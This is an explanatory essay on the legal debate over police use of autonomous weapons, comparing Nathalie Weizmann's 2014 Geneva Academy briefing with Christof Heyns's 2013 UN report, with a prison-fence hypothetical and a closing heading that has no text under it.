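# Nathalie Weizmann on human rights law and autonomous weapons in law enforcement

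## Weizmann's 2014 briefing and the law on police use of force

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments and campaigners have mostly debated the use of such weapons in war. Police officers, border guards and prison staff also use force, but under a different body of law that limits killing much more tightly. In November 2014 the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a research and teaching centre in Switzerland, published a 27-page briefing on autonomous weapons by the lawyer Nathalie Weizmann. On pages 11 and 12 she asks whether police could lawfully use such a weapon outside an armed conflict.

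A motion-sensor lamp over a garage door works on the same principle. The owner sets its range and sensitivity and goes to bed. The lamp then comes on for whoever walks past, burglar or neighbour, without anyone making a decision about that person. Replacing the lamp with a gun would make a crude autonomous weapon. A better one would use cameras and software to tell the burglar from the neighbour, but the owner still wouldn't decide whether to fire at a particular person.

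Specialists describe the human's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. With a human in the loop, the garage gun sends a picture to a guard and fires only if the guard presses a button. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a watching guard stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in, and Weizmann's definition of an autonomous weapon includes the words "without a human override".

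A weapon can be operated remotely without being autonomous. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and International Law*, a 2013 chapter on armed drones, Weizmann pointed out that human operators activate, direct and fire a drone's weapons, even from thousands of kilometres away, so those drones had a human in the loop. She also recorded doubts about whether an operator who must absorb a mass of contradictory data, or supervise several systems at once, can fully comply with the law. The same doubt applies to the guard on the loop, whose veto is of little use if she has to watch eight screens and has two seconds to decide.

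Autonomous weapons had no settled name in 2014. *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2014), a memorandum from the campaign group Article 36 to diplomats meeting in Geneva that May, lists "lethal autonomous robots", "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "killer robots" as names in use. The group objected that the word "lethal" leaves out injury, incapacitation and damage to property. This matters especially in policing, where officers often use force without intending to kill.

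### The author and the briefing

Weizmann came to the subject from the law of war. She studied science and law at McGill University and then took a degree at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, according to *Nathalie Weizmann*, her author page on Just Security, a law and security website where she sits on the board of editors. She has worked in private practice in Canada, for human rights organisations and for the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. She was a legal adviser for seven years at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and visits prisoners in conflicts. There she worked on detainees' rights, arms transfers and autonomous weapons, and represented the ICRC in the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations.

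By 2014 she was directing a project on counterterrorism and human rights at Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute in New York. She wrote the briefing in a personal capacity, so its conclusions are not those of Columbia or the Red Cross. She later joined the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs as a senior legal officer and still held that post when the IIHL (2022), an institute that teaches humanitarian law, published her biography.

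*Autonomous weapon systems under international law* (2014) came out of a Geneva Academy research project, *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, which Weizmann carried out with Milena Costas Trascasas and Stuart Casey-Maslen. The Academy and the UN's disarmament research institute held an expert meeting for the project. Costas Trascasas contributed to the briefing's text, and library catalogues credit it to both women. Most of the briefing covers questions other than policing, such as when one state may use force against another, how armies must choose targets, how governments should review new weapons, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. It appeared six months after the diplomats' May meeting, and about eighteen months after Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, reported on lethal robots to the Human Rights Council.

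Weizmann wrote about unmanned weapons again in *Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems Under International Law* (Casey-Maslen, Homayounnejad and Stauffer 2018), contributing the chapter on armed drones in armed conflict. Casey-Maslen wrote the chapters on law enforcement and the right to life. The Geneva Academy also returned to autonomous weapons in its project *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*, for which Maya Brehm wrote a briefing in May 2017.

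### Why the same shot can be lawful in war and unlawful in policing

Suppose a member of an armed group is asleep in a farmhouse. If the group is fighting a government in an armed conflict, and his continuing role is to fight, soldiers may generally attack him as he sleeps. His status as a fighter makes him a target even when he threatens nobody. If there is no armed conflict, anyone sent to the farmhouse is doing police work, even if they are soldiers. They have to try to arrest him, and they may open fire only if he becomes a danger to life.

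International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflicts are fought, sets the rule for the soldiers. As Weizmann set out in the drone chapter, it lets them target members of a state's armed forces, and members of an organised armed group whose continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting. They may not target civilians except while those civilians are taking a direct part. International human rights law sets the rule for the police. It binds states in how they treat people in both peace and war, and outside armed conflict, where humanitarian law does not apply, it governs the use of force.

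The two bodies of law also treat bystanders differently, which is easy to miss because both use the term "proportionality". In war, it means that commanders may launch an attack they expect to kill civilians, as long as the loss is not excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. In policing, where there is no military advantage to weigh, it means that the harm officers do must be proportionate to the threat the suspect poses and to the officers' aim.

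Much therefore depends on whether there is an armed conflict. In a UN report on drones that the ICRC reprints in its casebook, this question comes first, before whether a killing is targeted. Riots, internal tensions and many acts of terrorism fall below the threshold of armed conflict.

The hardest cases cross borders, as in Weizmann's example of a fighter in one country's civil war who moves to an uninvolved state and continues to take part in the fighting from there. On one view, the law of armed conflict still applies to him, so a missile could lawfully kill him and even, within limits, the people around him. The ICRC takes the opposite view, that the law of armed conflict no longer applies and the law of policing protects him. Weizmann called the human rights limits "far stricter" and cited Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor at the UN, who argued that drone killings outside armed conflict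 will almost never be legal.

"Law enforcement" therefore describes an activity, not a profession. The UN's definition of a law enforcement official includes soldiers and state security forces when they exercise police powers, especially arrest and detention. The *Resource book on the use of force and firearms in law enforcement* (2017), published by the UN's crime and human rights offices (UNODC and OHCHR), applies the same human rights rules to soldiers on police duty as to police officers.

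### Article 6 and the two UN texts behind it

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, provides that "no one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." Governments cannot suspend this rule, even in an emergency. The ban on arbitrary killing is also customary law, which develops from the consistent practice of states, so it binds countries that never joined the treaty.

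The rule depends on the meaning of "arbitrarily", which the article does not define. For police work, lawyers interpret the word largely through two UN documents. The General Assembly adopted the first, the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials, in December 1979. Its article 3 allows force "only when strictly necessary" and to the extent that an officer's duty requires. A UN crime congress in Havana adopted the second, the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, in 1990, and the General Assembly welcomed them that December without a vote.

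Neither document is a treaty, and sources differ on how much legal force they have. UNODC and OHCHR describe them as not legally binding, but note that regional and national courts treat their core provisions as authoritative. Casey-Maslen (2016), in *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, went further and wrote that many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding law. Weizmann had similarly argued, in a note to her drone chapter, that law enforcement standards fall within customary human rights law. A UN expert's 2006 report claimed only that the substance of the Code's article 3 and of Principle 9 reflects binding law. This narrower claim looks safer, since the courts rely on these provisions.

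From this material Casey-Maslen drew the tests for whether police force is lawful. Under the necessity test, officers may use force only when they need to, must use the lowest level that will work, and must stop once the need has passed. In a Colombian case that the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 1982, police had shot a group of kidnapping suspects without warning or offering them a chance to surrender. Forensic evidence showed that officers had shot one of them, Maria Fanny Suarez de Guerrero, several times after she had died of a heart attack. The Committee found that Colombia had arbitrarily deprived her of her life.

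Proportionality can forbid force even where it is necessary. If police can stop an unarmed thief only by shooting, the shot is necessary but disproportionate, so they must let the thief go. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Nachova v Bulgaria* (2005) that officers may not shoot a fleeing suspect who threatens nobody's life, even if they lose the chance to make an arrest.

Precaution applies earlier, at the planning stage. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had killed suspected terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court did not fault the soldiers for firing, but it found a violation of the right to life because the authorities had organised and controlled the operation badly. A state can therefore breach the right to life through decisions that people make well before anyone fires.

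### Principle 9 clause by clause

Principle 9 of the 1990 Basic Principles applies these ideas to firearms. It prohibits officers from using them against people, with exceptions.

One exception is self-defence, or the defence of others, against "the imminent threat of death or serious injury". Heyns, in a 2014 report on police laws, took "imminent" to mean seconds, not hours, and Casey-Maslen thought even this might be too generous. He also read "serious injury" narrowly, as injury that could kill. An attacker without a gun can still pose such a threat, for example with a knife, an iron bar or a car driven at someone, depending on the situation.

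Officers may also fire to prevent "a particularly serious crime involving grave threat to life", to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or to stop that person's escape. These clauses do not contain the word "imminent", and lawyers disagree about whether to read it in. Casey-Maslen was not persuaded that they should. His examples are a serial killer who has broken out of a high-security prison and a driver who crashes through a roadblock when police fear a terrorist attack. Others hold that these clauses no longer reflect international law. He observed that, if so, Belgium and France had broken the law in some of their recent counterterrorism operations. Even on his permissive reading, the cases are rare and none of them covers a threat to property alone, though some states do not accept that last limit.

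Under every exception, officers may fire "only when less extreme means are insufficient". An officer who could talk the suspect down, wait for colleagues or use a less dangerous weapon has to do so. Principle 10 adds that officers should identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time for the suspect to heed it, unless the warning would put someone in danger or would obviously be pointless. Principle 8, in the text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, does not allow governments to depart from the rules because of political instability or any other public emergency.

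All of this concerns shooting to stop someone, knowing that the person may die. The last sentence of Principle 9 covers shooting to kill, which officers may do only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Heyns called this the "protect life" principle and summed it up as a rule that the state may take a life intentionally only to save another. The official Spanish version muddles this point by restricting the intentional use of lethal weapons, while the English and French texts restrict intentional killing with them.

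The test for shooting with the aim of killing includes imminence, and the escape and arrest clauses provide no exception. Casey-Maslen's examples are a suicide bomber about to detonate a bomb in a crowded station and a hostage-taker about to kill. Officers may not shoot to kill unless they honestly believe that the finger is on the trigger or the bomb is about to go off.

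## The 2013 Heyns report on robots that kill outside war

Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. He devoted his 2013 annual report, which preceded Weizmann's briefing, to what he called "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, used the term for weapons that choose and attack their own targets, including some that a person supervises. He argued that the supervisor is out of the loop in practice if the machine decides in nanoseconds and the supervisor can't see the information behind its decision.

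The report, UN document A/HRC/23/47, has 126 numbered paragraphs. Most of its argument concerns war, but paragraphs 82 to 85 deal with the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict.

### Four paragraphs on use outside war

Heyns started with drones. Governments were already using them outside recognised battlefields, against suspected terrorists in countries where there might be no armed conflict and where human rights law therefore applied. He feared that states would come to see the world as "a single, large and perpetual battlefield" and kill people without meeting the legal conditions for doing so, and that LARs could make this worse.

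Heyns wrote in paragraph 84 that a government could use LARs at home to suppress its opponents, terrorise the population, break up demonstrations or fight a "war" on drugs. He cited the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. Some police officers, by contrast, may refuse an order to shoot at a crowd. According to UN Geneva (2013), he also warned the Human Rights Council in person about repressive governments using the robots in law enforcement, where human rights law alone applies.

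The legal analysis is a single sentence, paragraph 85. Heyns wrote that police use of LARs "creates particular risks of arbitrary deprivation of life" because the machines are bound to have difficulty meeting the stricter requirements of human rights law. He did not specify the requirements or explain the difficulty. He left it to later writers such as Weizmann to examine necessity, proportionality and precaution one by one.

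Heyns treated war much more fully than policing. In twelve paragraphs (63 to 74), he asked whether a robot could tell fighters from civilians and weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. A police robot would face some of the same problems, such as reading people's intentions, recognising surrender, and working out why a man is carrying a large piece of metal. A reader could use these examples to build the argument about policing that the report lacks, but it would still be about what machines can't do yet.

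### The argument from principle

In paragraphs 89 to 97, Heyns made an argument that would still apply if the machines improved. He wrote that most legal and moral codes assume that a human being makes any decision to kill or gravely harm someone. Machines may judge whether a ball was out, but they do not decide court cases, and legal systems are reluctant even to try defendants who are absent. Robots assist in surgery and disaster rescue, but they do not decide to kill anyone.

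For a legal version of this, he turned to Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against these weapons. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) reasoned that a decision to kill is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary. Applying the law to a particular person takes interpretation, because the facts are often ambiguous and the rule may not fit the case. In chess, by contrast, nobody has to ask whether the rules are appropriate to the position on the board. Asaro linked this to due process, which he described as essentially the right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to human understanding.

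Asaro therefore wanted a person to make every decision to use lethal force. He required that person to have training, information and time to think, and to be accountable afterwards. Someone who approves targets as they stream down a screen "may be no better than an automaton". If a machine proved better than people at telling targets from bystanders, he would have it advise the person making the decision.

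Heyns's paraphrase of Asaro's argument makes a stronger claim about the right to life than the original. In the paraphrase, a machine's decision to use lethal force is "inherently arbitrary", and every resulting death is an arbitrary deprivation of life. Asaro wrote that without human control there is "no way to guarantee" that force is not arbitrary. A long record of good performance might ease a worry about guarantees, but it would not make inherently arbitrary killings less arbitrary. Heyns did not distort Asaro's general position, since Asaro also held that no level of performance would justify replacing humans in matters of justice.

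If that firmer claim is correct, it settles the police question, because Article 6 prohibits arbitrary killing. But it gives "arbitrary" an unusual meaning. In the Colombian, Bulgarian and British cases, the judges and experts considered whether the force was necessary and proportionate, and how the authorities had planned the operation. People fired all the shots, so nobody had to decide whether a killing that passes those tests is still arbitrary because a machine chose the target. The word is undefined, so Asaro's reading is possible, but no case supported it in 2013.

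Heyns then asked whether it might be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", even if LARs could obey the law of war and would, on average, save lives. He called this an overriding consideration, because if it is wrong, no degree of technical success can justify deployment. He formally left the question open but clearly leaned towards thinking it wrong. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so should not have the power of life and death over humans. He thought a person has to make the decision and take moral responsibility for each life lost. He also quoted a description of LARs as treating people like "vermin", and himself likened the machines to a mechanised pesticide.

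### Does the argument carry over to policing?

Heyns drew much of the support for his argument from the law and history of war. He cited a Hague Convention rule that combatants must have a person in command, and the Martens Clause, which requires the application of "the principle of humanity" in armed conflict. Neither applies to ordinary policing. He also argued that the leaders who made the central decisions in the world wars later founded the United Nations because they had felt responsible for the devastation, but this has little to do with policing.

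His point about mercy is also somewhat weaker for policing. Heyns worried that robots built to meet the legal minimum would never show more restraint than that, whereas soldiers sometimes show "grace and compassion". A soldier who spares the sleeping fighter in the farmhouse shows grace because the law would let him shoot, but the law requires a police officer to hold fire there. An officer who may lawfully shoot can still show mercy by choosing not to, but the law already requires most of the restraint that Heyns hoped for from soldiers.

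The comparison with trials, however, suits police better than soldiers, because an officer has to judge what one person is doing, while a soldier may attack someone for belonging to the enemy's forces. Heyns also wrote that the need for a human decision applies "even in armed conflict", which suggests he thought it was easier to justify in peacetime. Asaro explicitly applied his principle to domestic policing, crowd control, border control and the guarding of prisoners, and he based it on human rights law as well as the law of war.

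The moral principle still applies to policing, but most of the legal texts Heyns cited for it no longer support it there. Asaro's appeal to due process is the obvious replacement, though Heyns barely used it. The principle would also make less difference in policing. In war it would protect enemy fighters, whom the law otherwise allows to be attacked. Human rights law already protects suspects from police, so the principle would change the result only where a robot could satisfy all the ordinary rules.

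All this is close to an argument from dignity, but the word "dignity" does not occur in the report. Heyns wrote about "the value of life" instead. He must have seen the word used in this debate, since Asaro's conclusion lists dignity among the things a ban would preserve. The UN's press release for the report, which Wittes (2013) reprinted in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, uses "human dignity" twice, once in a quotation from Heyns. Heyns made explicit arguments from dignity later. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) includes his description of unmanned force in law enforcement as an "affront to human dignity".

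### What Heyns conceded

Heyns conceded several points to defenders of these weapons. Future robots might be able to immobilise or disarm people instead of killing them, and they could keep a digital record that makes their actions easier to scrutinise (paragraph 52). They would not typically act from revenge, panic, prejudice or fear, they do not rape, and they would not torture unless someone programmed them to (paragraph 54). A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot to be safe, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first (paragraph 69). In his conclusions, Heyns accepted that lethal autonomous robots could foreseeably comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers (paragraph 109).

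He was mostly thinking of soldiers, but these points are at least as strong for police. An officer may shoot a man who is reaching for his phone because she fears it's a gun. A robot has no life to lose, so it can wait to find out. But waiting only helps when the robot is the one in danger. If the man is holding a hostage, waiting puts the hostage at risk.

Using robots to take fear and anger out of policing also removes conscience. A robot will not panic in front of a crowd, but it will also follow an order to fire on it, and Heyns doubted that robots could tell legal orders from illegal ones. Whether it is better to remove both emotion and conscience probably depends on who is giving the orders.

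### The responsibility vacuum

If an armed robot on a prison wall shoots an inmate who was climbing up to fetch a ball, someone should answer for the death. The robot can't, because it has no moral agency. In paragraphs 75 to 81, Heyns considered whether responsibility might fall on the programmers, the companies that built or sold the hardware, the commanders, the subordinates who deployed the robot or the political leaders.

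Heyns found problems with holding any of the main candidates responsible. A commander is normally responsible for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it beforehand and did nothing, or if he failed to punish it afterwards. But commanders may not understand a robot's programming well enough for that to be fair. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but product liability law was largely untested on robots, and probably no single person would understand how all the components interact. Victims might also have to sue in a foreign country without the money to do so. If none of the candidates is suitable, he wrote, the result is a "responsibility vacuum" and impunity for every use of the robots. He thought a weapon should count as unlawful if its nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

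The report's opening summary is blunter than this. In it, Heyns writes that LARs may be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised". Yet paragraph 81 lists ways to devise one, so he identified a serious risk without showing that it can't be fixed. States could assign responsibility before deployment or split it among several people. They could fit the robots with recorders and review the footage of every lethal use. They could also amend the rules on command and rely more on the state's own responsibility.

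The accountability vacuum is probably smaller in policing than in war. The inmate's family would usually sue in their own country, and a court could hold the state responsible for bad planning, as in *McCann*. It is much less clear which individual, if any, would stand trial.

### Burden of proof and moratorium

Heyns accepted that some uses of LARs might be lawful, but in the meantime he put the onus on whoever wants to deploy them to show that a specific use should be permitted in particular circumstances. He wrote that "considerable proof will be required". A police force could not meet this standard by pointing to good results on a battlefield.

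In paragraph 113, Heyns asked the Council to call on every state to declare a national moratorium. States would at least stop building, testing, acquiring, transferring, deploying and using LARs. The moratoria would last until states had agreed on an international framework, and a panel of experts would have a year to report on what the framework might contain. The proposal makes no exception for police. Heyns wanted the moratoria early because he thought vested interests would make control harder once the weapons existed.

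Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, replied within days in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They thought Heyns had presented the opposing case better than most supporters of a ban, but that a moratorium would have many of the same problems as a ban. They argued that it is hard in practice to say when a highly automated weapon becomes autonomous, and that the states most likely to sign up are those with the least invested in the technology. They also objected to giving UN human rights bodies the lead, arguing that the law of armed conflict already supplied robust standards. The practical objections also apply to police weapons, but the objection to UN human rights bodies doesn't, because the law of armed conflict sets no standards for ordinary policing.

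### The Human Rights Council, 30 May 2013

About two dozen states commented when Heyns presented the report. Wareham (2013) published their statements for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Pakistan wanted a ban modeled on the existing ban on blinding lasers. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium. The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and opposed a ban. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* reported that the United Kingdom had also rejected the moratorium, but its statement as delivered mentions only a ban.

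A few governments raised uses outside war. Switzerland was concerned about the rules on force in "situations of maintaining order", and Egypt about use for purposes unrelated to warfare. Sierra Leone asked whether it would be an extrajudicial execution to send a robot outside a conflict zone to kill a suspected terrorist who had never been tried. Russia asked what prospects LARs had in "non-combat processes". UN Geneva recorded no answer from Heyns to Russia's question. In his closing remarks, he said that both the disarmament and human rights communities should deal with the subject.

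Several governments wanted to move the debate out of the Council. The European Union argued that it belonged in arms control forums because humanitarian law governs the use of these weapons. Britain, France and the United States also preferred to hold it elsewhere. France and Brazil named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons of war, although Brazil wanted the Council to keep examining the issue as well. The talks moved to that convention, where an expert group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The European Union's argument holds for soldiers at war but doesn't address police use of these weapons.

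## Weizmann's analysis of the right to life in policing

Almost a year before Weizmann published her briefing, the project behind it considered police robots at an expert meeting that the Geneva Academy co-hosted in December 2013. Participants took the view that armed police robots need no new rules because the existing law on police force would apply to them. They also heard the argument that a robot could lawfully use lethal force only in highly exceptional cases.

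These positions fit together, since existing law already allows police to kill only in rare cases. But that law is written for human officers. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), governments must select officials with "appropriate moral, psychological and physical qualities", and officials must normally identify themselves before they fire. Nobody can screen a robot for moral qualities, so the meeting's view makes most sense if the robot counts as a weapon and the duties stay with the people who buy it, program it and switch it on. On pages 11 and 12, Weizmann tries to work out what those duties require when no officer decides to fire.

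### Possible uses and lawful grounds

Weizmann starts by saying that police might use autonomous weapons to fire tear gas or rubber bullets, guard the perimeter of a prison or deal with hostage-takers.

Including tear gas and rubber bullets widens the subject considerably, because police use them in many situations where they would never shoot to kill. The 1990 principles encourage governments to develop such weapons so that officers have less need of deadly ones. The principles also require governments to control the use of these weapons and to evaluate them carefully to protect bystanders.

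Suppose police point an autonomous tear gas launcher at a march. If the march is unlawful but peaceful, they have to avoid force, or keep it to a minimum if they can't. The launcher would need to distinguish a peaceful crowd from a violent one, and to detect that twelve people are throwing bottles while two thousand are trying to leave. It would also need to predict how the crowd will react to the gas. Heyns noted in 2013 that overwhelming force can backfire, and that psychologists warn that demonstrators may respond with more force of their own.

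Weizmann then identifies the rights that these uses would affect, including the right to dignity. Her argument is about the right to life and the conditions that police use of force must meet.

Police need a lawful reason to use any force. Weizmann cites Principle 9 for her list of possible reasons, but the list is wider than Principle 9, which deals only with firearms. Officers may push, hold or handcuff people for many reasons that would never justify shooting them. Under Principle 15, for example, prison staff may use force when it is strictly necessary to keep order. A wide list therefore suits a machine that blocks a doorway, but it is too permissive for an armed robot, where Principle 9 is the safer guide.

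Self-defence is the most familiar reason in Principle 9, but it mostly does not apply when no officer is present. A man who attacks a police robot with a crowbar is damaging property, and unless he also threatens a person, neither an officer nor a program may shoot him. In his 2013 report, Heyns suggested that a robot that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy the law of war. The same setting on a police robot would often be unlawful, because the return fire might protect only the robot.

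### What the machine would have to do

Necessity is probably the hardest test for a machine to pass. Principle 4 puts non-violent means first, and Principle 20 includes persuasion, negotiation and mediation in police training. Under Weizmann's analysis, an autonomous weapon would need comparable abilities, including the ability to negotiate with people and capture them.

A police negotiator may talk to a hostage-taker for nine hours, listening for signs that he is tired or bluffing, and may get a hostage out in exchange for food. An autonomous weapon at the same siege would have to either negotiate or recognise that someone else's negotiations were going well, and then hold fire for as long as talking might work.

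On capture, Weizmann relies on Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, who wrote that a lethal robot used in law enforcement would have to be able to arrest people. This requirement is all the more persuasive because Sassòli was optimistic about what such robots might do in war. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassòli (2014) argued that they might improve respect for the law of war, provided that they could one day perceive the necessary information and apply the law to it. He did not think that choosing targets in war required value judgements beyond a machine's ability. He had seen humans commit many violations in real conflicts, and wrote that his first feeling about the robots was hope.

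Police lawfully use rifles, which can't arrest anyone, but an officer holding a rifle can lower it and make the arrest herself. When nobody is holding the weapon, the ability to make an arrest has to come from somewhere else. It could come from officers waiting nearby, in which case the robot arguably only needs to be able to wait for them. But officers that close can usually decide for themselves whether to shoot, which makes the case for leaving the decision to a machine much weaker.

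Part of the proportionality requirement is easier to program. A manufacturer could build in a rule that the weapon never fires to protect property, which would prevent some unlawful shootings. Other cases are harder to settle with a fixed rule. A teenager with a kitchen knife poses a different threat when he is twenty metres from anyone than when he is in a crowded corridor, and he may pose no threat to others if he is holding the knife to his own wrist. The machine would have to estimate both the harm he is likely to do and the harm its weapon would do to him, and update these estimates as he moves.

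The people who plan the operation bear most of the duty of precaution. They choose where to put the weapon, what ammunition to load, which hours to run it and who can take over from it. Principle 5 also requires that anyone injured receive medical aid at the earliest possible moment, so deploying a robot that patrols alone and can only shoot is bad planning. Planning matters more than it does with human officers, because an officer who finds that the plan rests on a mistake can abandon it, while an autonomous weapon can do so only if its designers foresaw that kind of mistake. In *McCann* the soldiers acted on bad information from their superiors, and with an autonomous weapon, people in the position of those superiors make nearly all the human decisions.

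### An illustration: a prisoner on the fence

Weizmann concludes on page 27 that some autonomous weapons may be lawful in static, uncluttered places. A prison's perimeter at night seems to be such a place. In a hypothetical case that tests her conclusion, a prison has mounted a sentry system on its wall, with a rifle and no human override. At two in the morning, an unarmed prisoner crosses the empty yard and starts to climb the fence.

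The system can probably identify him as a prisoner because everyone else is in a cell or on duty, the staff wear tags, and nobody is standing near him. On a battlefield, correctly identifying an enemy fighter would resolve much of the legal problem, because his status usually makes him a target.

In a prison, identifying someone does much less to establish whether he may be shot. Under Principle 16, staff may shoot to protect someone from an "immediate threat of death or serious injury", or when it is strictly necessary to stop the escape of a prisoner who presents the grave danger described in Principle 9. The man on the fence is threatening nobody, and whether he would be dangerous outside depends on facts that a camera in the yard cannot detect. He may be serving eight months for fraud, or he may have killed two people and promised to kill a witness. The prison could load a list of dangerous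 prisoners into the system, but the system would then rely on a judgement an official made when compiling the list, perhaps years earlier.

Even if the man on the fence is on the list, the shot must be necessary. It may not be if there is a second fence, if guards are ninety seconds away, or if he is stuck in the wire. He may also come down if a loudspeaker gives the warning that Principle 10 normally requires, so the system would have to distinguish a man who has begun to climb down from one who has lost his footing.

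The empty yard also counts against firing, even though it makes the prisoner easy to identify. Nobody else is within his reach, so nobody is in danger while the guards run over.

A rubber bullet that would only bruise a man on the ground may kill him if it knocks him off a fence from five metres up. The system would therefore need to account for the fall as well as the impact of the bullet.

Hostage-taking presents the opposite problem. Someone's life is in immediate danger, so the police may have a strong legal reason to shoot, but the room is crowded and the captor may have made a hostage wear his jacket, which could make him hard for a machine to identify. Judging by Weizmann's examples, a machine would tend to identify people most reliably in situations where police have the least need to shoot them.

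Her conclusion holds in a narrow form. A high-security prison might hold only people whose escape would endanger lives, like the serial killer in Casey-Maslen's example, and the guards might have no other way to stop a man who had crossed the last fence. A sentry system that switched on the floodlights, gave a warning, waited and only then fired might conceivably be lawful. It would have to shoot to stop him, since preventing an escape does not in itself justify shooting to kill. A court could also ask, as in *McCann*, why the authorities had planned things this way, and they would struggle to answer if they could have built another fence instead of installing a gun.

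### Accountability after a shooting

Weizmann treats the state's duty to investigate killings by police as part of protecting the right to life. The 1990 principles require a prompt, detailed report to the authorities responsible for review, and give the dead person's dependants access to an independent process, including a judicial one.

Investigators can ask an officer what she saw and whether she honestly believed that a life was in danger. They can't question a sentry system this way, so they would have to examine the sensor data and the software, and ask the people who installed the system what they expected it to do.

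Like Heyns, Weizmann notes that recording devices can help with accountability. A recording from the yard would show whether the prisoner was climbing up or down when the system fired. It would not necessarily explain why the system fired, unless the designers had also made the system log the steps that led to the shot.

Weizmann cites Principle 24 on the liability of superiors. It requires governments to hold senior officers responsible if they knew, or should have known, that officials under their command were using unlawful force, and did not do everything in their power to prevent, stop or report it. A sentry system is not an official, so a court would have to stretch the text to cover it. Even then, Principle 24 would apply more easily to a second shooting than to the first, because a prison governor who leaves the system running after it has shot a harmless climber knows what it does.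 For the first shooting, her liability would depend on what the tests had revealed and whether she could have understood them. Heyns saw the same difficulty with military commanders.

Weizmann also discusses remedies for victims and their families, who may be able to claim against the state even if no individual stands trial.

### Weizmann and Heyns compared

Suppose the prison now puts a guard in the control room with a button that stops the sentry system from firing. Under Weizmann's definition, the system is no longer autonomous. Heyns would still count it as a lethal autonomous robot if the override were only nominal. His approach suits policing better, because under Weizmann's definition a police force could avoid the analysis by adding an override that nobody has time to use.

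Heyns's definition is also narrower because he distinguished autonomous systems, which can function in open and changing surroundings, from automatic ones, which need a structured and predictable environment. A sentry system that watches an empty yard and fires at whatever crosses a line may be only automatic by this standard. Heyns might therefore not have called the weapon autonomous in Weizmann's most promising setting for a lawful autonomous weapon. Real products are also hard to classify. Heyns listed the Samsung guard robots on the border between North and South Korea, which people operated but which also had an "automatic mode", so an operator could presumably change such a robot's legal category by changing a setting.

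Heyns and Weizmann also differ over weapons that are not meant to kill. In 2013 Heyns wrote about *lethal* robots, and mentioned less lethal force mainly as a possible benefit of future machines. Weizmann treats tear gas and rubber bullets as uses of force that need a legal justification of their own. This is an improvement for policing, and Heyns (2017) later favoured dropping "lethal" from the name so that it would cover such weapons. Amnesty International (2014) had gone further than either. It told diplomats meeting in Geneva that May that it supported a prohibition that would include "less-lethal robotic weapons", in and out of armed conflict. Weizmann's analysis could allow a robot that fires tear gas, if the robot passed the tests.

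Weizmann differs from Heyns most in method. Heyns had a single sentence on the law of police force, while Weizmann takes the legal conditions one at a time and asks what a machine would need to do to meet them. Her approach is more useful to a police lawyer who has to advise on a particular weapon. But technical progress could weaken her conclusion, because each requirement that engineers meet removes one of her objections, while Heyns's argument of principle would be unaffected.

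Weizmann and Heyns take similar positions on the burden of proof, which Heyns put on whoever wants to deploy the robots. Weizmann holds that states should not use autonomous weapons "unless and until" they can do so lawfully. This also makes non-use the default and requires the state to show that its weapon complies, although Heyns was more explicit about how strong the evidence must be.

Heyns and Weizmann differ more in their remedies. Heyns's moratorium would have stopped production and testing as well as use, while Weizmann's condition applies only to use. Under her condition, a company could go on developing a police robot, and a government could deploy it once satisfied that it complied with the law. This has the advantage of allowing tests, without which nobody can find out whether a machine recognises surrender. But it depends heavily on governments judging their own weapons honestly.

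Heyns described the weakness of such judgements in 2013. The main treaty duty to review new weapons, in Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, relies on each state's good faith, and states do not have to publish the results. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reported that a few delegates at the May 2014 meeting suggested these national reviews would be enough, but many other delegations and civil society experts disagreed. Because the duty also belongs to a treaty about armed conflict, a prison service that buys a sentry system no army uses might never have to carry out the review, although the 1990 principles would still call for rules against firearms that present "an unwarranted risk".

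Weizmann used Heyns's 2013 report elsewhere in the briefing, but her policing pages sensibly cite a talk he gave in May 2014, since the report contained little on policing. STIAS, a South African research institute, described the report as dealing with autonomous weapons "in the context of armed conflict" when it announced a lecture by Heyns. It said he would present a further report, on police use, to the General Assembly in October 2014.

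## The right to dignity and human control over police weapons, 2014 to 2026

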